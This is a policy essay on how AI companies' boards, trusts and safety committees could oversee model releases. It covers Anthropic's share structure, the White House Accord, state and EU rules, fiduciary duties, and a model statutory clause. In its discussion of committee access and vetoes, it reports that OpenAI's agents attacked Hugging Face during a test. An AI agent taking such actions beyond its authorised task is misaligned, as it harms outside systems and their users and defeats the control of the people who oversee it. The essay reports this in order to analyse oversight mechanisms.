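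The front page of the prospectus describes how the trust elects directors but not how anyone could overrule it. Thezvi, who read the filing in detail, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which carries votes only on limited matters. Their voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

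If thezvi is right, the people whose decisions Anthropic's trust is most likely to question can overrule it. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get Sam Altman reinstated. In a similar dispute at Anthropic, employees could vote with the founders against the trust. Tying employees' votes to charitable pledges should give less weight to those who care mainly about their own wealth, but employees who give away their shares can still be loyal to Dario Amodei.

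One argument for giving the founders so much control is that public investors can't force a sale to a reckless bidder or elect directors who promise to cut safety spending. According to The Straits Times, the company's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. But each founder held more than 240 million Class A shares at the end of September 2026, some as options. A costly delay would therefore still hurt the founders financially or reduce what they could give away, while the trustees would lose nothing.

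Power shifts toward the trust as the founders leave. The Class F share eventually expires, and the employees' Class E stock expires with it. After that, thezvi expects the trust to run the company, but he thinks this will happen well after Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. If so, the founders will have made the most dangerous decisions before the trust gains full control.

### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

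Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Reuters, in a story carried by KSL, lists its members as Narasimhan and Liddell. According to loops, the trust elected both, and neither works for Anthropic.

Unlike most people in AI, Narasimhan has experience with products that regulators must approve before sale, but he also runs a large company. Because the committee has only two members, it will depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff choose to show it. The full board can ordinarily take back the committee's authority. The committee's meetings and reports should give directors some protection from lawsuits alleging poor oversight.

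The nominating committee, which helps choose directors, is less independent. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts "controlled companies." Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's power over its board, according to Reuters, and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust is meant to keep management in check, but its power over the board has allowed a manager to help pick directors. The trust still elects its own directors, so her influence over those seats depends on how much the trustees rely on the committee's suggestions.

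### Google, Meta and xAI

Only three companies have ever given a body the power to override investors for the sake of a mission, according to a Fortune article about a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. They are Ben & Jerry's and two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list.

Google has closed its external AI council, and Meta's Oversight Board has no power over the release of AI models. Mark Zuckerberg also holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace any director who tries to stop him.

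Meta's record on children's safety shows how little other stockholders can do in that situation. Activist investors raised the issue at annual meetings for years, and the company pushed back, according to The Straits Times. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The investors had identified a real danger to the company but lacked the votes to make it act.

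xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose recent share sale concentrated power in Elon Musk, its chief executive, according to The Straits Times. A founder with that much control can accept a costly delay without worrying about a revolt by stockholders. If he prefers to release the model, his directors would have to defy the person who can remove them.

All three companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary pledge that includes a commitment to have a board committee. Zuckerberg and Musk could honor it and still choose the directors who sit on the committee.

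### What twelve companies have promised

Most large AI developers set out their safety procedures in a frontier safety framework, a policy for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company finds, measures and reduces risks and decides who is responsible for them.

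Stelling and colleagues gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, supported by quotations from the company's framework. One criterion was whether the company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% for describing a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The other eight, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, apparently scored nothing.

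Overall scores were low. Anthropic had the highest at 34%, Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best-scoring company's practices on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest in risk governance, which covers decision-making, audits, board oversight and transparency. The best existing practices would have earned 75% there, but the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Companies in other industries have employed internal auditors for decades, so the lack of them can't be explained by the fact that nobody yet knows how to control some of AI's technical risks.

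Most of the frameworks also left unclear who made the final decision or could veto it, and used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps like pausing development. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. If every company does that, standards can fall across the industry while each company can claim to be no worse than the rest.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company could do badly because it didn't describe a strong committee, or do well by making promises it doesn't keep. The criteria follow an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and someone with a different idea of good risk management might rank the companies differently. But the lack of detail is a problem under any ranking, because outsiders can't check a promise that doesn't name the person responsible.

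Companies revise these frameworks, so the scores may not describe the current versions. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification. A company can usually change its own policy without asking an outsider.

### Has anyone said no?

A committee might never use its veto because staff fix dangerous models before a veto is needed, or because directors object in private and persuade the chief executive to wait. But a committee that approves everything would have the same public record. As Aprill told Stokel-Walker, it is hard to know how well these companies govern themselves because the law requires them to publish so little.

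An announced delay would not prove a safety body's influence either. A chief executive may postpone a model because engineers are worried, a competitor has just had an accident, or the product isn't ready. Outsiders could credit the safety body only if they knew that it had asked for the delay and that management had wanted to go ahead.

Some of that evidence may eventually come out at Anthropic, because stockholders who suspect wrongdoing can ask to inspect the minutes of its safety and risk committee. The trust's deliberations are harder to find out about, since the trust doesn't have to make public filings. At OpenAI, the attorneys general are the outsiders best placed to ask whether the committee has ever refused a release.

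## What would a statutory requirement say?

No American statute appears to require an AI company to have a board safety committee. Legislators have mostly told developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, and a company can do both without changing who decides on a release. Fan and Nguyen have proposed a board committee, and six companies signed an accord at the White House that calls for one, but neither the proposal nor the accord gives the committee clear power to stop anything.

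### Three experts on the board

Fan and Nguyen made their proposal after studying OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and finding that unusual corporate structures had not settled the companies' conflicts over safety. Much of their evidence came from OpenAI, where Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team for controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024. Other safety staff had also left. They also looked outside the companies, at a Biden executive order, a Senate policy plan and the copyright and privacy suits against AI developers, but none of these directly addressed the safety worries that had led to the unusual structures.

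Fan and Nguyen propose that state corporate law require every AI startup to have an AI Safety Committee of three independent directors, all of them AI safety experts from universities, AI labs or the private sector. They suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the trade group for startup investors, could publish a list of willing candidates. The list would be convenient, but it would give investors, who profit from fast releases, a say in who counts as a safety expert.

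The committee would keep up with AI's risks and benefits to the corporation, with help from in-house and outside experts. It would review a compliance framework, recommend it to the full board, require periodic audits and set up a structure for holding management to the framework. Fan and Nguyen concede that startups need nearly all their money to build models, but they don't consider the requirement too onerous. The direct cost surely wouldn't be too onerous for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

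They model the rule on the audit, compensation and nominating committees of listed companies. But the federal regulation they cite is mostly about disclosure, and requires a company to "state whether or not" it has such committees. The requirement to have audit and compensation committees comes from securities law and stock exchange rules, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). If a statute required only disclosure, a company could comply by stating that it has no safety committee.

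### What the proposal leaves open

Fan and Nguyen never define "AI startup." Their article focuses on companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. But Google and Meta are not startups, xAI belongs to SpaceX, and Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026. Read literally, the requirement could miss most of the largest developers and still cover a five-person company that sells a scheduling app built on someone else's model. A legislature could fix this fairly easily with thresholds for computing power and revenue.

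It is harder to decide whether the committee should have a veto. Fan and Nguyen describe a committee that recommends a framework to the board, and they don't mention any power over releases. Suppose three of the eight directors at the hypothetical Larkspur AI form the committee and want to hold back the model that gives usable instructions for attacking power grids. They recommend a three-month delay, but the other five directors vote to release the model, and it goes out on schedule. The committee would still have been of some use, because the five could not later claim that nobody had warned them.

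The proposal also sets no penalty. If Larkspur's directors refused to appoint a committee, they would be knowingly breaking the law, which is a breach of loyalty that an exculpation clause doesn't cover. But a stockholder seeking damages would have to show that the missing committee had cost Larkspur money, which it wouldn't have done until something went wrong. A court might order the board to appoint a committee, but if the board then chose three people who were unlikely to challenge management and met twice a year, the stockholder would again have to prove bad faith.

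Fan and Nguyen are also unclear about whom the committee serves. They write that it would make safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders," but in their conclusion they hope it will safeguard humanity's interests. These aims usually coincide, since a company rarely profits from its own accidents. But Larkspur's three-month delay would prevent far more expected harm to the public than it cost and still leave stockholders worse off. The committee's vote might therefore depend on whether it served stockholders or the public.

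### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

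Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the terms at length. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models commits to four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
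- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement. It receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it must ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

The last commitment matters in a Delaware oversight suit, where a warning counts as a red flag only if it reaches the directors. Under the accord, the auditors' warnings would go straight to them. A committee that must ensure repairs also has a more definite job than one that recommends a framework. But the quoted terms don't define "independent," set a minimum number of members, require any member to understand AI, or let the committee delay a release. Larkspur's committee could therefore truthfully report that engineers were fixing a fault while customers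 were already using the model.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor will look at.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding," but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Duball describes it as a stopgap while Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress remains at an impasse. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and they promised to carry them out whether or not the law required it. A legislator could use that statement, because six companies that have promised to have a board committee would struggle to argue that one is unworkable. They could still object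 to a veto or a fine, since they agreed to neither.

#### What the companies have done since

On December 3, officials met the signatories and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to do three things by December 31, 2026: form the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how they would put internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. By that date, each company also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the accord. This commitment has the weakest wording, although it is probably the easiest to meet. Hiring a competent auditor of frontier models in four weeks sounds much harder.

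Anthropic's safety and risk committee, whose two members don't work for the company, would probably satisfy the accord already. OpenAI's position is less clear because its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, not to the company's own board.

Nvidia's experience in November raises doubt about how well independent directors can resist political pressure. Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, during a scandal unrelated to model safety, while the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. The board said on November 17 that it did not intend to bring him back, but reversed itself by November 23 after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Directors who are independent of management can still give way to the White House, which would matter if a safety committee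 wanted to stop a model that the administration wanted released.

### Plans, auditors and boards

American companies remain largely free to decide how to govern AI risks, according to Chambers. Many have set up committees led by their legal and compliance departments, but these usually consist of managers, who can't overrule the chief executive. California's SB 53 narrows this freedom mainly by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and update it every year.

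The framework must describe the internal governance practices that will ensure the company follows it, and how the company uses outsiders to assess its risks. But the company chooses those practices. Larkspur could write that its chief executive alone decides on releases after reading a report from the safety staff, and the statute would not require the company to involve its board.

SB 53 involves directors most directly through its whistleblower protections. Large developers must give employees who handle catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If Larkspur's engineers used this channel to warn about the power-grid model, its directors would find it hard to claim they didn't know. SB 53 doesn't specify what they must do next. New York's RAISE Act also relies on published safety plans and incident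 reports.

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would rely on oversight from outside the company. Private organizations approved by the state would certify developers that met their standards, and certification would help a developer defend itself against some lawsuits. Developers could choose whether to apply. The bill as introduced let each certifier decide whether to require a board safety committee.

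Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the federal FRONTIER Act in November 2026, after Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would expand safety incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for companies that use AI to help build new models with little human involvement. It would override only weaker state laws. The reported changes do not include a board committee. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to work on AI safety bills, and Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has asked Congress to let the government halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. A government with that power would depend less on directors, but it would still need the company's staff to tell it what a model can do.

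The European Union comes closest to requiring a board body. Its AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from 2025. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter must assign responsibility for managing severe risks at every level of the company. They are presumed to have done so if, among other things, a specific committee of the supervisory board, such as a risk or audit committee, oversees this work. The overseer can also be "another suitable independent body," such as a council, so OpenAI's nonprofit committee might qualify. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

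The code also requires a senior executive to support and monitor the management of these risks. The company benefits from the presumption only if that executive does not also run the business that creates the risks. This seems sensible, because a committee that meets four times a year needs someone inside the company whose job is to watch the risks between meetings. But the code doesn't give the committee a veto either.

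| Measure | Board body | Safety plan | Outside assessment | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Nguyen | Three independent experts | Internal compliance framework | Periodic audits, auditor unspecified | Proposal |
| White House Accord | Independent committee | None specified | Auditor of the company's choice | None |
| California SB 53 | None | Published framework | Company describes its use of outsiders | Binding |
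| California SB 813 | None | Set by the certifier | Voluntary certification | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, reported rewrite | None reported | Disclosure on AI that builds AI | Audits on AI that builds AI | Bill |
| EU code of practice | Board committee or other independent body | Framework sent to the regulator | Outside evaluators in most cases | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |

Outsiders can learn from a published plan what a company has promised, and from an audit whether it has kept the promise. But neither gives anyone inside the company the power to refuse to go ahead. A committee can have that power, but without an audit it has to rely on management's account of the model. A legislature that wants an effective committee will therefore probably have to require an audit as well.

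### Changing the duty instead

A legislature could also leave boards as they are and change directors' legal duties. Law professors writing about finance after the 2008 crisis made two proposals of this kind. In *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014), John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon noted that the failure of a very large bank damages the rest of the economy. Most of the bank's stockholders also own shares in other companies, so a bank that pursues its own stock price can take risks that are bad even for its own investors. Armour and Gordon argued that the directors and officers of such firms should face more liability for careless risk-taking than the business judgment rule normally allows.

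The argument carries over to AI fairly well. Suppose an index fund owns 5% of every listed company, including Larkspur. Releasing the power-grid model immediately would earn Larkspur an extra $600 million, of which the fund's share is $30 million. The safety staff estimate that an immediate release would also cause an expected $5 billion in damage. If half of that fell on other listed companies, the fund's expected loss from that damage would be $125 million, so it should want Larkspur to wait.

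James McRitchie's similar argument against Meta's directors failed under existing law, but a legislature could change that law, perhaps only for companies big or dangerous enough to matter. The rule would still not cover injuries that didn't reduce other companies' profits.

Steven Schwarcz avoided this limit in *Misalignment* (2016) by proposing a "public governance duty" for managers of systemically important firms. He observed that a gamble can be worth taking for a firm's investors but bad for the public, which bears much of the loss if the firm fails. Managers would owe the public a duty not to take such gambles. Larkspur's directors would then have to weigh the whole $5 billion of expected harm against the $600 million, whoever owned the company's shares.

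Banks are easier to fit into this scheme than AI companies. Regulators already decide which banks are systemically important, and they have long measured banks' capital and likely losses. Nobody can measure the danger of a new model that well. If Larkspur's directors decided that the chance of disaster was 0.05% instead of 1%, the expected harm would fall to $250 million and an immediate release would look justified. A director who wants to release the model has a strong incentive to believe the lower figure, and a new duty wouldn't improve his estimate or ensure that a skeptic checks it.

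Either duty would also need someone to enforce it. Schwarcz's proposed duty would protect people who mostly own no stock, so a regulator would have to sue on their behalf or the legislature would have to give them a new right to sue. The weaker protection for honest mistakes that Armour and Gordon suggested would expose part-time directors to claims far larger than their wealth. Many good candidates would decline to serve, and those who accepted might delay harmless models to protect themselves. A cap on damages would help, but it would also make the duty easier to ignore.

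### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration, not the text of any bill. It requires a committee and changes its members' duty, and it offers answers to the questions that Fan and Nguyen leave open.

> 1. *Coverage.* This section applies to a corporation that has trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.
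> 2. *Independence.* The board shall maintain a safety committee of at least three directors. No member may own stock in the corporation or a competitor, or have worked for either in the past two years. Stockholders may remove a member before the end of a term only for cause.
> 3. *Expertise.* At least one member must have experience in testing or securing advanced AI models. At least one other must have managed safety in another hazardous industry.
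> 4. *Information.* The head of safety shall report to the committee every quarter and within 24 hours of a serious incident. The committee may question any employee, inspect any test result and hire advisers at the corporation's expense.
> 5. *Veto.* The corporation shall give the committee its safety assessment of a new model at least 14 days before releasing the model. The committee may suspend the training, testing, use or release of any model for up to 90 days at a time if a majority finds in writing that there is a substantial risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The rest of the board may not overrule the committee.
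> 6. *Duty.* In using these powers, members shall put preventing that harm ahead of the financial interests of the corporation and its stockholders. A member who acts in good faith is not liable for damages.
> 7. *Remedy.* The attorney general may ask a court to enforce this section. The court may halt a release and impose a penalty of up to 5% of the corporation's revenue in the previous year.

The coverage rule borrows the thresholds in SB 53, which are easy to check but crude. They leave out a laboratory that has $5 billion from investors but no sales yet, and a small model trained to imitate a large one. Lower thresholds would bring in many companies whose models could not do serious harm. The rule would also apply to SpaceX because of xAI, so a rocket company would need three directors for AI oversight.

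Banning members from owning stock removes a reason to favor release. Meta would have to change its policy, which has required outside directors to own at least $750,000 of its shares. Paying committee members in cash costs the company little, but directors with no stake in its success may undervalue a good model's benefits to users. The two-year ban on former employees has a bigger drawback, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them or have recently left.

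The protection against removal would stop Zuckerberg from dismissing a committee member during a dispute. He would still have enough votes to choose that member's replacement at the next election, and until then Meta would have to keep a member who turned out to be merely stubborn. An outside trust or a regulator could appoint the committee instead, but then stockholders would lose their say in choosing directors who can halt the company's main business.

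The six companies that signed the accord would need at least 18 committee members. Fan and Nguyen would require all 18 to be AI safety experts, while the clause above requires only six, one per committee. The looser rule makes recruitment easier and brings in people who have run safety programs at drug companies or airlines. But the two non-specialists on each committee may defer to the specialist and not notice when the specialist is wrong about a model.

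Direct access to staff addresses a problem that has apparently already occurred. According to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. A committee that could question those employees might have heard their concerns in time, if it had known whom to ask. However, managers may write blander reports once they know a reader can stop their project, and more people will learn which models can help with an attack, and how.

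The veto is the most expensive part of the clause. If three months' delay costs Larkspur $600 million, 14 days cost about $90 million. The company would have to wait that long before every new model, even if the committee had no objection. It could do much of its other launch preparation during the wait, so the cost would usually be lower. A 90-day suspension, which two people could impose, would cost the full $600 million. Those two people might be wrong, and hospitals might spend those three months without a model that would have helped them fend off hackers. The veto covers testing as well as release because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

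People would also argue over the word "substantial". Larkspur's staff put the chance of disaster at 1%, which would be a low risk of a failed product launch but a very high risk of an attack on the power grid. Naming a percentage in the statute would not help, because the committee could not measure the risk precisely enough to apply it. The drafter therefore has to accept some litigation over the word.

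The special duty would divide the board. On safety, three of Larkspur's directors would put the public first while the other five still answered to stockholders, and the five might discuss awkward subjects without the three. OpenAI's charter avoids this split by requiring all directors to consider only the mission on safety questions, but a director can persuade himself that revenue serves the mission. The special-duty clause makes that harder because it names the harm members must prevent. It also protects members from damages. That should make the job easier to fill, but it raises Berle's objection that managers freed from their duty to stockholders may answer to nobody.

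The penalty has to be large because a company could treat a small one as a cost of doing business. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, which Larkspur, with revenue of $4 billion, could earn back in a few hours. Under the clause, it would risk up to $200 million. Enforcement would depend heavily on the attorney general, who may be too busy, too friendly with a large local employer, or too eager for publicity. Victims would have to use other laws, as the plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack are trying to do with California's computer-fraud statute. A right to sue under the clause itself would make enforcement less dependent on one official, but it would also invite a lawsuit each time the committee approved a model and something went wrong.

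## Do fiduciary duties argue for or against a requirement?

Directors' duties are a good argument for a mandate, because directors who serve stockholders faithfully will sometimes take a gamble that is terrible for everyone else. The same duties would make a weak mandate largely ineffective, since a committee that can only advise, or that must still put stockholders first, would let most of those gambles go ahead. Giving the committee a veto and a duty to the public would stop more of them, but it would then answer to almost nobody, and a capable regulator could do much of its work more directly.

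### A good bet for stockholders

Suppose a company is worth $200 billion and its directors are deciding whether to release a model. The release would earn $5 billion but carries a 1% chance of a disaster that does $2 trillion in harm. The company could pay its victims at most $200 billion, and limited liability protects the stockholders' other property. Stockholders' expected loss from a disaster is therefore 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion, for a net expected gain of $3 billion. Society bears the full $2 trillion, so its expected loss is $20 billion, or $15 billion after counting the company's profit. The business judgment rule would protect directors who waited, but directors who trusted these figures and cared only about stockholders would release the model.

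The conflict depends on how likely the disaster is:

| Chance of disaster | Stockholders expect | Society expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Gain of $4.8 billion | Gain of $3 billion |
| 1% | Gain of $3 billion | Loss of $15 billion |
| 3% | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $55 billion |

Releasing the model benefits stockholders on balance if the risk is below 2.5%, but it benefits society only if the risk is below 0.25%. These figures leave out the model's benefits to its users, which would have to exceed $15 billion to justify a release at a 1% risk.

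The $200 billion may also be gone by the time the victims sue. Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, dismisses as "nonsense" the theory that stockholders profit only after a company has satisfied everyone else with a claim on it. Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, points out that companies pay out profits all the time and stockholders often recover their whole investment from companies that never make up for the damage done by products such as tobacco, asbestos and opioids. If the company in the example had already paid out half its value in dividends, its stockholders' expected loss would fall to $1 billion and the release would look even better to them.

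The conflict is smaller at a more valuable company. Anthropic ended its first day of trading in November 2026 worth $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). If the disaster wiped out a company of that size, a 1% risk would cost its stockholders an expected $17.5 billion, and they too would want to wait. So limited liability distorts decisions most when the developer is smaller or the disaster would cost more than even the largest company is worth. A high valuation reduces the conflict only if victims can prove that the model hurt them.

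### A committee that does the same sum

Adding a committee does not change these figures. If its members owe the usual duty to stockholders, they will approve the release for its expected gain of $3 billion, and they will have no reason to use a veto. Giving them a duty to the public without a veto makes little difference, since the rest of the board can outvote them. The objection that a committee would reach the same decision as the board is therefore right about any mandate that omits either the veto or the changed duty, at least when the risk is around 1%. At a public benefit corporation, members may count the public's losses, but the statute lets them give those losses little weight.

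A committee with the ordinary duty could still stop some releases by bringing safety information to the board. Suppose managers tell the directors that the chance of disaster is 0.5%, which is low enough for stockholders to gain from the release, but the safety staff put it at 3%, which is high enough for them to lose. A committee that hears directly from the staff could change the decision, and doing so would serve stockholders. The duty of oversight also gives directors a reason to act on the staff's concerns, because they risk liability if they ignore a clear warning.

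This is the best argument for a committee that can only advise, but it applies only to risks high enough to be bad for stockholders. If managers estimate a risk at 0.5% and the staff estimate it at 1%, and both figures are below that level, the better estimate gives the directors no new reason to act.

Members also have to see the danger in what they read. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita (2023) drew lessons for AI boards from Sam Altman's firing and return at OpenAI. He recommended directors with "cognitive distance", meaning that they see AI's risks differently from the people who build it. According to Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, he thought the board that fired Altman may have had too little of this distance because so many of its members were AI experts. He had the same worry about the more conventional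 business people who replaced them. If he is right, Fan and Nguyen's committee of three AI experts might receive every warning and be no more alarmed than the engineers were.

### Two masters

Changing the committee's duty invites a different objection, that directors who owe duties to two groups are accountable to neither. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), by Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, makes the modern case. It argues that corporate leaders have little incentive to help other groups at stockholders' expense, whatever they promise, and that telling them to look after everyone mainly makes it harder for stockholders to hold them to account. A director could excuse poor returns by saying he was protecting the public, or excuse neglecting the public by saying he was protecting returns.

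In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) apply a version of this objection to AI. They study "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who choose their own successors. They think such guardians may do too little, as critics usually worry, but may also do too much and hurt both the mission and the investors.

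Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021, the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was ever worth. The next year, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls, so the directors' decision ended up securing the sales they had wanted to end.

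Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's firing, which nearly made OpenAI investors' stakes worthless. Altman returned in a stronger position, and some of the researchers best known for caution left to start competitors. Fried and Reiter treat the firing as partly about safety, though the independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust.

Two episodes are limited evidence, and neither involved a body that could only order a pause. The Ben & Jerry's directors took a public position in a bitter political dispute, and OpenAI's directors tried to permanently remove a popular chief executive. A 90-day suspension expires automatically and doesn't require anyone to lose their job.

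A mandate would also change the conditions that made OpenAI's board weak. OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave for Microsoft because Microsoft's managers did not answer to a similar board. If every frontier developer had a safety committee, employees who objected to a delay could not avoid that oversight by moving to another developer.

The two-masters objection is strongest against an open-ended instruction to balance interests, like the one in the public benefit corporation statute. A committee member required by statute to put preventing mass casualties first serves only one master on that question. But nobody can easily correct him, because the illustrative clause that puts public safety first also shields him from damages and early removal. If he blocks a harmless model, the company could lose billions and have to wait until the next election to replace him.

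That is a real drawback of changing the duty, but if a drafter leaves the duty alone, the committee will approve the $2 trillion gamble. The drafter has to choose between members who do too little for the public and members whom stockholders can't easily restrain. Limiting the public duty to catastrophes, and each suspension to 90 days, reduces the harm that members with a public duty can do to the company by mistake.

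### Protection for cautious directors

Supporters of a mandate can also argue that it would protect directors who want to wait. Ordinary law already provides most of that protection, since courts rarely question a business decision that directors can connect to the company's long-run value. Weiss (2026) similarly finds that many of the supposed advantages of AI startups' special structures, such as freeing managers to put the public first, are largely available to an ordinary corporation.

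Directors don't always know how much discretion the law gives them. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that boards choose profit partly because they think they have a duty to maximize stockholders' wealth. A mandate would correct that belief, but a one-sentence statute confirming that directors may put public safety first would do so with less burden.

The mandate's extra protection is mostly against pressure from investors. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Tallarita says that if Anthropic makes a safety decision that is bad for profits, its stock price will react and private investors will have reason to put pressure on the company. An ordinary director has to defend such a decision as his own judgment, but a committee member whose statute puts safety first can reply that the law required it, and investors would gain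 less by arguing with him. An advisory committee could not give that reply, because the board would have been free to ignore its advice.

A veto could also help when someone tries to buy the company. In 2017, Hart and Zingales described takeover bids as a cause of "amoral drift", the tendency of public companies to give up their social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, sets out their reasoning. Suppose a careful company's shares trade at $100 and a bidder who plans to cut its safety program offers $110. A stockholder with 1,000 shares can make $10,000 by selling. He may dislike the bidder's plan, but his shares will almost never decide the outcome, so he doesn't feel responsible for it and sells. Directors who foresee this may cut the safety program themselves to raise the share price and keep their jobs.

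Public benefit status lets the directors reject the bidder, but the stockholders would still want the extra $10 a share. A required committee with a veto would still be there after the purchase. The bidder could not be sure of profiting from a reckless release, so he might not offer $110. But he could choose the committee's next members, so the veto would deter a patient buyer less.

### Employees with billions at stake

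Tallarita was the first to apply Hart and Zingales's idea of amoral drift to AI companies, in his article on Altman's return. He wrote that it will be hard to contain the profit motive with an inventive governance structure, and that no corporate planner had yet found a "waterproof solution". Hart and Zingales had worried mainly about scattered public stockholders, but OpenAI's board failed to keep Altman out in 2023 even though the company had no public stockholders.

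The *Harvard Law Review* chapter explains this with the idea of "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who have a large share in a company's future profits. OpenAI and Anthropic took power away from ordinary investors but gave equity to the people they most needed to keep. AI companies are unusually exposed to pressure from superstakeholders because they depend on scarce researchers and on computing power from a few large technology companies. Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it when it helped Altman return.

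Anthropic's flotation has increased the amount of money at stake. NPR reports that its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its stock, and that each of the seven founders has more than $20 billion. A delay that lowered the share price by 2% would cost the employees about $4.6 billion together. Employees other than the founders could sell at most a tenth of their holdings on the first day, so most of their new wealth still depended on the share price.

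The founders and stockholders can also dissolve the company's trust if all seven founders and a majority of the voting stockholders agree. Tallarita imagined a dispute over whether to delay a very advanced model by a couple of months for extra tests. The founders and employees could then "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights", he told NPR. A single founder could save the trust by siding with it, but the threat of dissolution might still make trustees more cautious about using their power.

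So far Anthropic's founders have not behaved quite as the theory predicts. On November 30, eleven days after the company went public, Dario Amodei wrote that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile blog post, reproduces the announcement. The delay is some evidence against rapid drift, but the founders themselves thought it wise, so it doesn't show what would happen if the trustees wanted a delay and the founders did not.

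Amoral drift would threaten a required committee too. Even members who owned no stock would work with people who had billions at stake, and the founders might have chosen them because they were agreeable. Tallarita thinks directors need a positive reason to pursue the social goal as well as independence from investors and executives. That reason might come from outside scrutiny of their decisions or from incentives tied to the goal. A mandate that relied only on independence would therefore probably weaken over time, while one that made the committee explain its approvals to a regulator would have a better chance of staying effective.

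His other advice is to ally safety with the profit motive. Amodei has claimed that the two already go together. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told Fortune that business customers want models they can easily control and understand. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as a model that deletes their files, but much less plausible for a rare catastrophe. In the $5 billion example, waiting would be profitable only if customers rewarded the company's caution with more than $3 billion. A hospital might pay extra for a model that protects its own patients' records, but it has little reason to pay to prevent an attack on a power grid in another country.

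### The same rule for every rival

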